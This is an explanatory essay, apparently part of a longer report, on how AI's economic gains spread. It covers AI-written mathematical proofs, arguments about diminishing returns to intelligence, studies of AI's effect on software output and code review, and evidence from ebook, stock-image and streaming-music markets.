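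The ability to write formal proofs may be worth more than the theorems. Programmers can use tools like Lean to prove that a program meets its specification, but the labour has usually been too expensive outside a few critical systems. If AI can cut a proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, checking ordinary software this way could become affordable. People would still have to specify what the software should do, and the proof wouldn't show whether they had specified the right thing.

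### What has changed for mathematicians

For most of history, checking a proof meant following its ideas. Alpöge's proof is certified, yet he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He chose the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Rubinstein has started a readable account for the original hypothesis, with help from several AI models. Its second version is 265 pages and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Campante reports in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that Tao has also remarked on how hard OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is to understand.

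Filipe Campante, an economist, thinks this difficulty could make human experts more valuable, because someone has to understand a result before people can use it. He draws an analogy with an experiment he and three colleagues ran with a German newspaper, Süddeutsche Zeitung. They asked some readers to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Those readers then trusted all news less, including that paper, but visited it more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. The analogy may not hold, because readers valued the newspaper when they had no better way to check a picture, whereas Lean already checks proofs, and Tao himself turned to AI for help in understanding the Jacobian counterexample. AI might therefore soon provide the help that Campante expects people to need from experts.

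Publishing and credit are changing too. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions that Buckmaster held back a result because he had not yet verified it in Lean. According to Scientific American, he also alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The method built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Córdoba said he was "a little bit in shock". In June, before most of these events, mathematicians including Tao published the Leiden Declaration. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, lists the risks they warned of, including uncredited human work, dependence on closed and expensive systems, and results announced by press release instead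 of in journals.

TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote of losing "a principal guiding light" but also expected a dawn across science. Whether the rest of science benefits depends on how far success in mathematics carries over.

### Is there a best possible intelligence?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof is either valid or invalid, so a developer can train a model through huge numbers of attempts, errors and corrections. TechSpot notes that this is harder where correctness is less clear-cut, as in creative work. A model can also test a mathematical idea without waiting for results from a machine, a patient or a customer.

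On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith discusses several people who doubt that more intelligence brings ever larger gains, including François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI. Chollet thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into useful skill, and he thinks this efficiency has a maximum. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. If a person already reached 80% of the maximum, a perfect mind would be only 25% better. Chollet accepts that clever people aren't at the limit yet, and that machines have more speed and memory. But he thinks people can get much of that advantage from notebooks, computers and other tools.

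Chollet's argument depends on how close people are to the maximum, which he does not measure. Chess gives him some support. Steve Newman observes in Second Thoughts that computers beat every human player, yet mostly choose the same opening moves that people had used for decades. The Navier–Stokes effort is evidence against him, or at least makes the limit less important. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. A large group of mathematicians with good tools might have done the same work, but nobody could have assembled them for four days. An employer gains from that speed whether or not it counts as intelligence.

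### When the answer isn't in the data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Smith quotes, argue that many important tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that no reasoning can remove because the outcome is partly chance. They think trained people are already close to that limit in many fields. As a test of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software.

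A common way to score such forecasts makes the claim precise. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

and lower is better. The first term is irreducible. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a team says 60%. Its average score is 0.22, and a perfect forecaster's is 0.21, so even perfection reduces the error by less than 5%. On questions like this, AI could be much better calibrated than people and have little to show for it.

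The formula takes the true chance as given, but the best forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, Understanding AI reported. One miss at 10% is weak evidence about their skill. Alpöge, who made his discovery late on 15 November, could have forecast this far better that evening than any outsider, without being a better reasoner about politics or science. AI could likewise lower the error by reading more reports, in more languages.

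Forecasting contests can separate the effect of better reasoning from that of gathering more information. If AI and trained teams receive the same information, a large win for AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people reason near the limit. If each side gathers its own information, AI might win because it searches more widely, and the people who pay for forecasts would still benefit. A fair test of the original prediction would also give the human side the teams and software that Narayanan and Kapoor allow it, so beating lone amateurs would not settle the question.

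Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that people know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. This works very well in code, mathematics and most administrative work, where what lies between the known facts is predictable and answers are easy to check. It works badly in complex systems, where even a smarter reasoner has to get new facts from the world itself. Smith explains that chaos makes this worse, because a tiny error in measuring the present can grow into a huge error about the near future, so collecting more data helps less and less.

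Sosin's account fits 2026 well so far. AI is proving theorems, while Smith finds that American long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago. But the account does not show how many new facts people need. Scientists may be able to make some discoveries from data they already have. Newman gives the example of general relativity, which physicists did not need in order to explain the observations of the time, and which might have come much later without Einstein.

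### Small advantages that multiply

Newman's argument that skill compounds across the layers of a complicated job gives a reason to expect large gains even if AI reasons only slightly better than people. Suppose AI is 20% more productive than people at every layer. Over n layers it works 1.2ⁿ times as fast. But cleverness does not shorten the time spent waiting for a crane or an experiment. If such waiting takes up a fraction w of the original time, the whole project speeds up by

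1 / (w + (1 − w)/1.2ⁿ).

| Layers | No waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| No limit on layers | no limit | 5 times | 2 times |

Mathematics belongs in the first column and drug development much nearer the last, so the same small lead could transform one field and barely change another. Assuming an equal gain at every layer is generous, because routine steps may leave little room for talent. Newman therefore expects the largest gains on complex and novel problems. He also expects sudden thresholds, because a slightly more able system can easily do a task that its predecessor could not do at all. Claude's progress on the Riemann hypothesis between August and November looks like an example.

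### Gains without superhuman reasoning

Smith accepts that intelligence may have diminishing returns but still expects large productivity gains, by three routes. The simplest is copying artificial minds. A company can add them by building data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Machines that do more of the economy's tasks also raise the accumulation multiplier. Copying requires chips, electricity and, for physical work, good robots, but not reasoning beyond the human level.

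His second route concerns know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The skill lies in countless small tricks spread among its employees, none of whom could explain them all. China's lead in refining rare earths rests on similar tricks, built up over four decades. Smith suggests that a rival could record its workers and machines with sensors and let AI propose many small improvements, most of which would fail. Those trials would provide the contact with reality that Sosin asks for. Smith gives the example of improving every production process five times as fast, but this is a hope rather than an estimate. AI could choose trials better and learn from them faster, but it would still have to wait for a furnace to heat up.

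The third route is the most speculative. Smith thinks the world may contain regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". Human language seems to have them, since linguists never reduced it to simple rules, yet language models produce it fluently. If plasma, turbulence or parts of social life have such regularities, AI could exploit them even if it did not improve on the sort of science people already do. If these systems are truly chaotic, more computing will not help much, and nobody knows in advance which ones are.

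Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* takes a position between those who doubt an explosion and those who expect one. He proposed studying the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists study the returns to labour or capital, and asking what else a task needs. His list of limits includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, chaos, human institutions and the laws of physics. Some of these are absolute, but others weaken with time because an intelligent system can design better experiments, build new instruments or find ways around a slow procedure. For biology, he guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He considered this forecast radical, yet it still leaves years of waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment.

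## What has AI changed in programming, and how much of it reaches users?

Programming is the first large occupation in which AI does much of the work, so it is the best test yet of how far the gains from AI spread. Programmers with AI tools write several times as much code as before, but they release only moderately more software, and the many new apps have not attracted more users in total. However, AI has made possible some projects that nobody would have started by hand.

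Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, its author opens a pull request so that colleagues can check the changes and merge them into the main version. From time to time, the team publishes a release, a numbered version for users.

### How much code does AI write?

Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code came from AI, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both companies sell AI programming tools, and outsiders cannot check either figure. AI's share of the code also differs from its share of the work. If a programmer spends a morning finding the cause of a bug and then asks AI for a one-line fix, the fix still counts entirely as AI-written code.

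Outsiders can count the traces that AI tools leave in pull requests. *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker run by the company Amplifying, found marks of AI agents on 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests in late September. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and reports that the share of their pull requests with traces rose from zero in early 2024 to 17% by the end of the period. These counts are too low because programmers often submit AI's work under their own names.

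### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI tools without spending limits, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

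The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of this rise, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started, and the rest came as they kept using the tools.

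The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods give average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. If the main estimate is right, AI accounts for about 14 of the 44 pull requests per developer in April. The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code that month, which would be about $61 per extra pull request, not counting other costs such as review time.

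The increase in pull requests does not seem to come from programmers splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target set by managers. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes both more than doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the additional code accomplished.

Results from earlier studies vary widely. In several randomised trials, programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, while a trial with early-2025 tools found that experienced open-source developers became 19% slower. Among 16,223 Microsoft engineers, people produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The age of the code may explain some of this variation, according to He and colleagues. At the company they studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created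 since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This matters for the wider economy because many banks and governments run on code far older than this company's.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed programmers' work further, through releases and into the app stores. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

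The economists studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents edit files and run programs while the programmer supervises. Autonomous agents complete a task on their own and submit a finished pull request. The table gives the percentage rise at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and two of its columns are calculated from the economists' model.

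| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | All three tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (input) | no limit | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so no single group had the full 180% rise in commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. To check their method, Demirer and colleagues applied it to Docker, a tool without AI, and found a 23% rise in commits. They treat this as an upper bound on how much their method overstates AI's effect.

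The 30% rise in releases is less certain than the rise in commits. That figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Results also differ between interactive tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code released 29% more, while those who adopted GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex released about as much as before. This may be because Claude Code's adopters are more skilled.

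The model explains why the gains shrink. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the new stage, such as checking and coordinating. If output at one stage grows by a factor G while human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75 · G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

Demirer and colleagues chose the constants to fit the autocomplete results. The 0.75 measures how much each stage depends on the one before it. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which means code is a poor substitute for human effort.

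Applying the formula five times converts a gain in lines of code into a gain in releases. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3, which gives 9% more releases. Unlimited code would raise that figure by less than half a percentage point. If the model is right, a tool that only writes code had already delivered nearly everything it could in 2022. Further gains have to come from AI that helps with the later stages, as agents do, or from people who put more effort into those stages. The model leaves out this extra human effort, although a programmer who saves three hours of typing can spend them on testing.

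### What happens after the code exists?

A simpler calculation gives the same overall result. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77, of the original time, so a team can release 30% more often. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how programmers divide their time. The 36% is calculated here as the share that would make the rise in commits consistent with the rise in releases. With that share, instant coding would raise releases by 56%. To double releases with coding 2.8 times as fast, a team would also have to do everything else about 1.7 times as fast.

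Review is the first of those other steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company handled the difference mostly by letting AI review code. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI-written pull requests still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

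So far, this has done the company no obvious harm. It merged 85% of its pull requests, down slightly from 91%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about flat. But the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality when reviewers become more lenient, and neither figure would reveal defects that take a year to surface.

Open-source projects seem to review even less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people and AI together had no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor.

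Code that passes review can still fail on unusual input or on another operating system, so testing also takes time, even when AI writes and runs the tests. Deciding what to build is harder to speed up, because customers often have to try something before a team learns what they want. New code then has to work with the systems customers already have.

The last limit is people's attention. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

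The additional apps may be worse, or people may not find them. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations. Their totals also cover only new apps, so they would not include improvements to old apps, such as faster speeds or fewer crashes.

### Would better models close the gap?

Gains from AI grew over time in both studies, but the researchers interpret the growth differently. He et al. link it to practice, since output rose as developers used the tools more. They could not separate the effect of practice from improvements in the models, because new models arrived while use was rising across the company.

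Demirer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better models. They followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code and found that the gain levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no later rise. This suggests that a much better model could raise output quickly, even among people who already know how to use AI. If practice matters more than the model, companies would need months to benefit even from a superhuman AI programmer.

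### The rewrite that nobody would have done by hand

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage memory themselves. Mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, and says that they would never have done it.

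In May 2026, he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Three years of engineers' pay would overstate the rewrite's value, because nobody was willing to spend that much on it. If the team would have paid $165,000, its value to them was between that amount and the engineers' pay. A calculation based on hours saved in existing work would miss this value, because nobody had been doing the job.

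Users also benefited. In a test that ran the same task 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. The new version is 2–5% faster and fixes 128 bugs, though it introduced 19 known bugs that the team has since fixed. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, but Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Improvements like these have some value to millions of people, even though they produce no new apps.

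Even here, writing code was a small part of the work. Claude wrote nearly 800,000 lines on the first day, but none of them worked yet. Much of the remaining time went into fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then passing the tests. Claude Code adopted the Rust version about five weeks after the team merged it, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust files in his own copy. But on 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, he noted that Bun's latest full release still dated from 12 May, before the rewrite.

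The project suited AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks tested whether it did. Few companies have such thorough tests. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet public. The estimate of how much work the project would have taken by hand is his own.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thinks the rewrite shows that projects are no longer locked into the language they started in. If companies could move old systems into modern languages this cheaply, AI might become more useful in the kind of code where He and colleagues found little gain.

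### Could cheaper software change other industries?

Spending on software is about 2% of GDP, so the direct gain from making it free would be small. But the indirect gain could be larger, because nearly every industry uses software and many businesses would use more if it were cheaper. A clinic that keeps its appointments in a spreadsheet might commission a scheduling program, and a small factory might commission one to plan the work of its machines. The main gain would then come from shorter waits for patients and fewer idle machines rather than from savings on programmers.

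Whether spending on software would rise depends on how strongly firms respond to its price. Suppose the price halves. If firms buy 0.5% more software for each 1% fall in price, they end up with 1.4 times as much, and spending on it drops from 2% of GDP to about 1.4%. If they buy 2% more for each 1% fall, they end up with four times as much, and spending doubles to 4% of GDP. Another halving of the price would be worth nearly three times as much in the second case as in the first.

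The flat usage in the app stores is a reason not to assume the stronger response, and so is the fall in computers' share of income since the 1990s as they became cheaper. But phone users have limited time for apps, whereas companies can run programs in the background without anyone looking at them. Demirer and colleagues do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of such a boom might happen.

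National accounts could show part of this change as a rise in software's share of GDP while the price of a given program falls. But statisticians mostly value a company's in-house software by what it cost to make. If AI lets a bank produce twice as many programs with half the staff, measured investment could fall while the bank gets more software. Surveys of how many programs companies use, and for which tasks, would help correct this.

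The industries that buy software would provide more direct evidence. If the argument is right, hospitals, insurers and freight companies that add a lot of new software should increase their output per worker faster than similar organisations that add little, and the difference should appear after the software is in use. This comparison could mislead, because well-run companies may adopt new software sooner and improve faster anyway. A trial could avoid this problem by giving AI programming help to a random half of a group of small firms and tracking every firm's costs and sales for several years.

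## What happens in the creative industries when production becomes nearly free?

AI can now write a novel, draw a picture or record a song for very little money, and people are using it to make far more of all three. Consumption has grown much more slowly than supply. So far, consumers seem to have gained modestly, while many creators earn less per work or face more competition for attention.

### Why a novel differs from a program

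Copies of ebooks, songs and programs already cost almost nothing before AI, so only the first copy has become cheaper. But a company can run a program in the background, while a film is of no use until someone spends two hours watching it. Cheaper films don't give people more free time, so the time for a new film mostly comes from another film, a game or sleep. Works in the same genre also replace one another easily. A reader who wants a detective story can choose among thousands, but a hospital that needs a scheduling program can't use a payroll program instead.

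Cheap production should raise the number and variety of works more than it raises total spending, and shift income from some creators to others. Consumers can gain even if spending falls. Economists measure that gain as *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price.

Suppose a reader would pay up to $12 for a novel that costs $8, which gives her a surplus of $4. AI then writes a free novel that is worth $10 to her. She reads that instead and is $6 better off, but the author of the first novel loses an $8 sale. GDP falls if she saves the money, but if she spends it at a restaurant, GDP stays the same and only the book trade shrinks. Since an ebook costs almost nothing to copy, nearly all of the lost $8 was income, so reader and author together are about $2 worse off until the author finds something else to do.

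A second reader would never have paid more than $5 for a novel, so he bought none. If the free novel is worth $4 to him, he gains $4 and nobody loses a sale. The total benefit of cheap creative work depends on how many people are like him.

### Four markets since AI arrived

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) studied a random sample of 331,360 of the ten million ebooks that appeared on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examined a large marketplace where businesses and journalists license stock images. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports figures for April 2026 from Deezer, a French music streaming service.

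| Market | Works produced | Works used | Creators' income | Benefit to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebooks, Reimers and Waldfogel | Monthly releases tripled | AI books get 61% fewer ratings than others | Not measured | Surplus from new books up 7% in 2025 |
| Self-published novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues | 20% of titles have substantial AI text | Those titles make 12% of sales | Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres | Not measured |
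| Stock images, Goldberg and Lam | New images up 78% | Sales up 39% | 23% fewer active artists without AI | Variety up 28–35% |
| Music on Deezer, The Decoder | AI tracks are 44% of uploads | AI tracks get 1–3% of plays | Fraud diverts royalties unless caught | Not measured |

### Books: many more titles, a little more value

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through an AI-text detector. It flagged almost no titles from before 2023 but more than 60% of new titles by late 2025. Monthly releases of travel books rose ninefold, while those of literature and fiction rose by only about a third.

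Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by the number of reader ratings, which closely tracks sales. AI books get fewer ratings partly because new and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap in ratings remained. The gap is also shrinking. In a separate sample of eight subcategories, a typical AI book drew about 11% as many ratings as a human one in 2023 and 22% in 2025.

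Their estimate of the consumer surplus follows from two numbers. Let *a* be the fraction of all use of new books that goes to AI books. Let ρ measure how alike readers find books, from 0, if another book is no closer a substitute than any other pastime, to 1, if all books are interchangeable. As long as reading takes up a small part of people's time, AI books raise the surplus from new books by about

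(1/(1 − a))^(1−ρ) − 1.

Reimers and Waldfogel set ρ at 0.443, based on their earlier work. At that value, their 7.2% gain implies that AI books drew about 12% of use in 2025, although they made up more than half of releases. With ρ at 0.75 the gain is 3.2%, and with ρ at 0.25 it is 9.8%. If AI books became appealing enough to draw 60% of use, the surplus would rise by about two thirds, and at 90% it would be at most 3.6 times as large. Those larger gains assume that readers can take time from other pastimes. If films and games improve as much as books do, readers will have less reason to switch to books.

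The 7% leaves out every book from earlier years, so it does not measure the gain in the value of reading as a whole. The estimate has also changed a lot. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a later calculation put the gain at 5%, or 10% at the peak rate of releases. If the number of titles had not grown, the lower average quality would have cut the surplus by 13%. In the abstract of a further revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel write that AI books raised the surplus "only modestly".

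The effect on authors' income is less clear. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models now publish more books, and concluded that AI had not displaced them. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that each book earns less. They compared revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales for books released in 2023 and in 2025. Among novels with no AI text, revenue fell in seven of eight genres. It rose, by 35%, only in the group that includes fantasy and horror, where AI was adopted latest and least widely. The two findings are compatible. For example, an author who publishes two books instead of one, each earning 60% as much as before, makes 20% more in total.

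Human authors also added titles, which may have contributed to the fall in revenue per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. Those multiples are weak evidence about the whole market, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so started almost empty. Some AI books sell very well. Eight titles under one author's name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's commission.

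### Images: more sales, fewer artists without AI

The stock-image study has the strongest design of the four. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI images on most subjects but, for legal reasons, not on those that included brand names, so Goldberg and Lam could compare subjects where AI images were allowed with similar subjects where they weren't. But artists may have moved to the subjects where AI was banned, which would exaggerate the decline elsewhere.

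Buyers liked the new images enough to license 39% more images in total, although sales of images made without AI fell. Since the number of new images grew twice as fast as sales, the average image became less likely to sell. Sales here count licensed images rather than spending, because buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. The effects were largest for niche subjects, where nearly all new images were made with AI and sales rose by the largest percentage.

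Evidence from other platforms suggests that artists post less when AI art competes with them for viewers' attention. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied a site for manga- and anime-style art after the launch of a prominent image generator. They found that illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted less and that viewers bookmarked their work less often. Those who drew popular characters such as Pokémon, and so faced the most AI competition, cut back most. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, reports that artists became less active on one Chinese platform after it launched an image generator, and more active on another after it banned AI art, at least in the short term.

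AI can also make artists try less hard. In an experiment with professional illustrators, *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that AI produced quick early improvements but made further effort less rewarding. Many illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final picture.

None of this has yet shown up clearly in artists' pay. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) found little sign of falling earnings among artists whose work was more exposed to AI, and mixed evidence on employment. But the earnings data end in 2023, before most of the changes in the book market.

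### Music: half of the uploads and almost none of the listening

Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026. By July, these tracks made up more than half of daily uploads for the first time, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026).

Most plays of AI tracks come from bots. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reported that Deezer classed up to 85% of these plays as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. If AI tracks get 1–3% of all plays and 85% of those plays are fake, real people listening to AI music account for only 0.15–0.45% of all plays.

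That figure understates how much people might listen to AI music, because Deezer excludes the tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. It also covers only entirely AI-generated music. According to The Decoder, a Rolling Stone investigation found that top producers and songwriters quietly use AI generators, and their songs count as human.

Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee don't spend more when they listen more. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. If AI tracks earned a tenth of an unchanged pool, everyone else would share a tenth less. Fraud can shift income even when nobody is listening. A North Carolina man pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million in royalties through automated plays of hundreds of thousands of AI songs. The streaming service Deezer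 excludes such plays from its royalty payments.

### Films and games

Films and large games combine writing, images, sound and often acting, which all have to fit together. The manga study suggests that this slows AI down. Comic artists lost less ground than illustrators because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next. A film needs that consistency for two hours, and a game needs it whatever the player does. Better AI could remove this obstacle, but audiences would have no more time to watch or play.

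The economy's gain then depends on how studios use the savings. If AI halves the cost of a film and studios make as many films as before, half the workers and equipment become available for other things. If studios make twice as many films for the same audience, they spend the savings competing for the same viewing hours. In that case, audiences gain only from greater variety and the chance that some of the additional films are better than anything they would otherwise have watched.

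### The case that the gains are larger than spending shows

Cheap production can serve people whom the old market left out, such as the reader who would not pay $8. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) describes an early example from a marketplace where customers order artwork. After an advanced image generator leaked, average prices fell, but orders rose so much that total revenue rose too. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders rather than expensive commercial ones, and established artists kept most of the market. This is good evidence that demand for personalised work exists, though customers in 2022 and 2023 could not generate pictures as easily as they can now.

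People can also benefit from making things that hardly anyone else sees. A family memoir with five readers adds almost nothing to a surplus that economists calculate from ratings. But for books, this uncounted benefit is probably small. Amazon now lists about 2.4 million more ebooks a year than it did before language models. If each were worth $100 to its maker, the total would be $240 million, about 0.02% of what arts and culture add to US GDP.

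Making the same hours of entertainment more enjoyable could matter much more. Suppose 340 million Americans each spend three hours a day on entertainment, and personalised stories, songs and games make each hour worth 50 cents more to them. The gain would be about $186 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of GDP, even if nobody spent an extra dollar. At $5 an hour, the gain would be ten times as large. Entirely new media, such as games that invent a plot for each player, might bring gains of that size. But the book data do not show such gains yet. Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the 200 most popular new titles in each category and month.

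### The case that the gains are smaller

Audiences may prefer work by people. In a 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. But in an earlier survey for Deezer, 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test. Among streaming users in the 2026 survey, 74% believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, yet 57% of the people who joined Deezer that October already had at least one such track in their library. Deezer sells its detection technology, so it benefits from interest in labels.

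None of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so dislike of AI does not explain why AI books sell less. This suggests that the difference lies in the books or their marketing, and could disappear as AI improves. If labels became common, a preference for human work could still protect some creators' income. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI* that reliable proof of human authorship would then have economic value. Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer plans to offer a switch by the end of 2026 that excludes AI music from searches. The number of subscribers who use it will be better evidence of a preference for human work than a survey.

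Too many works could also make good ones harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which, beyond some point, this congestion outweighs the benefit of more AI content. Reimers and Waldfogel's surplus estimate can't rule that out, because in their model an additional book never makes readers worse off. The rise in stock-image sales is better evidence that the market had not reached that point, at least where staff check every submission by hand.

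Law limits producers more than consumers. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of the expression, and writing a prompt does not meet that standard. A company may hesitate to spend heavily on a film that anyone can copy, but audiences lose nothing when a cheap song lacks protection. Licensing rules have more visible effects. The stock-image marketplace requires a person's permission for pictures showing their likeness, and artists without AI kept more of the market for pictures of people than for other subjects. Courts could raise costs further by making AI companies pay for the works they train on. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US copyright case, the judge suggested that a flood of competing works might decide whether such training is legal, although he had no evidence of one before him.

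## How long would firms and institutions take to use it?

A factory or a hospital may need years to change how it works. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity substantially, partly because firms had to reorganise before they benefited. About a quarter of American firms now use AI, most of them probably lightly. Early superintelligence could do much of the reorganising itself. That would shorten the delay a great deal in office work, but much less where firms need new equipment, permission or evidence of safety.

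### Why electricity took forty years

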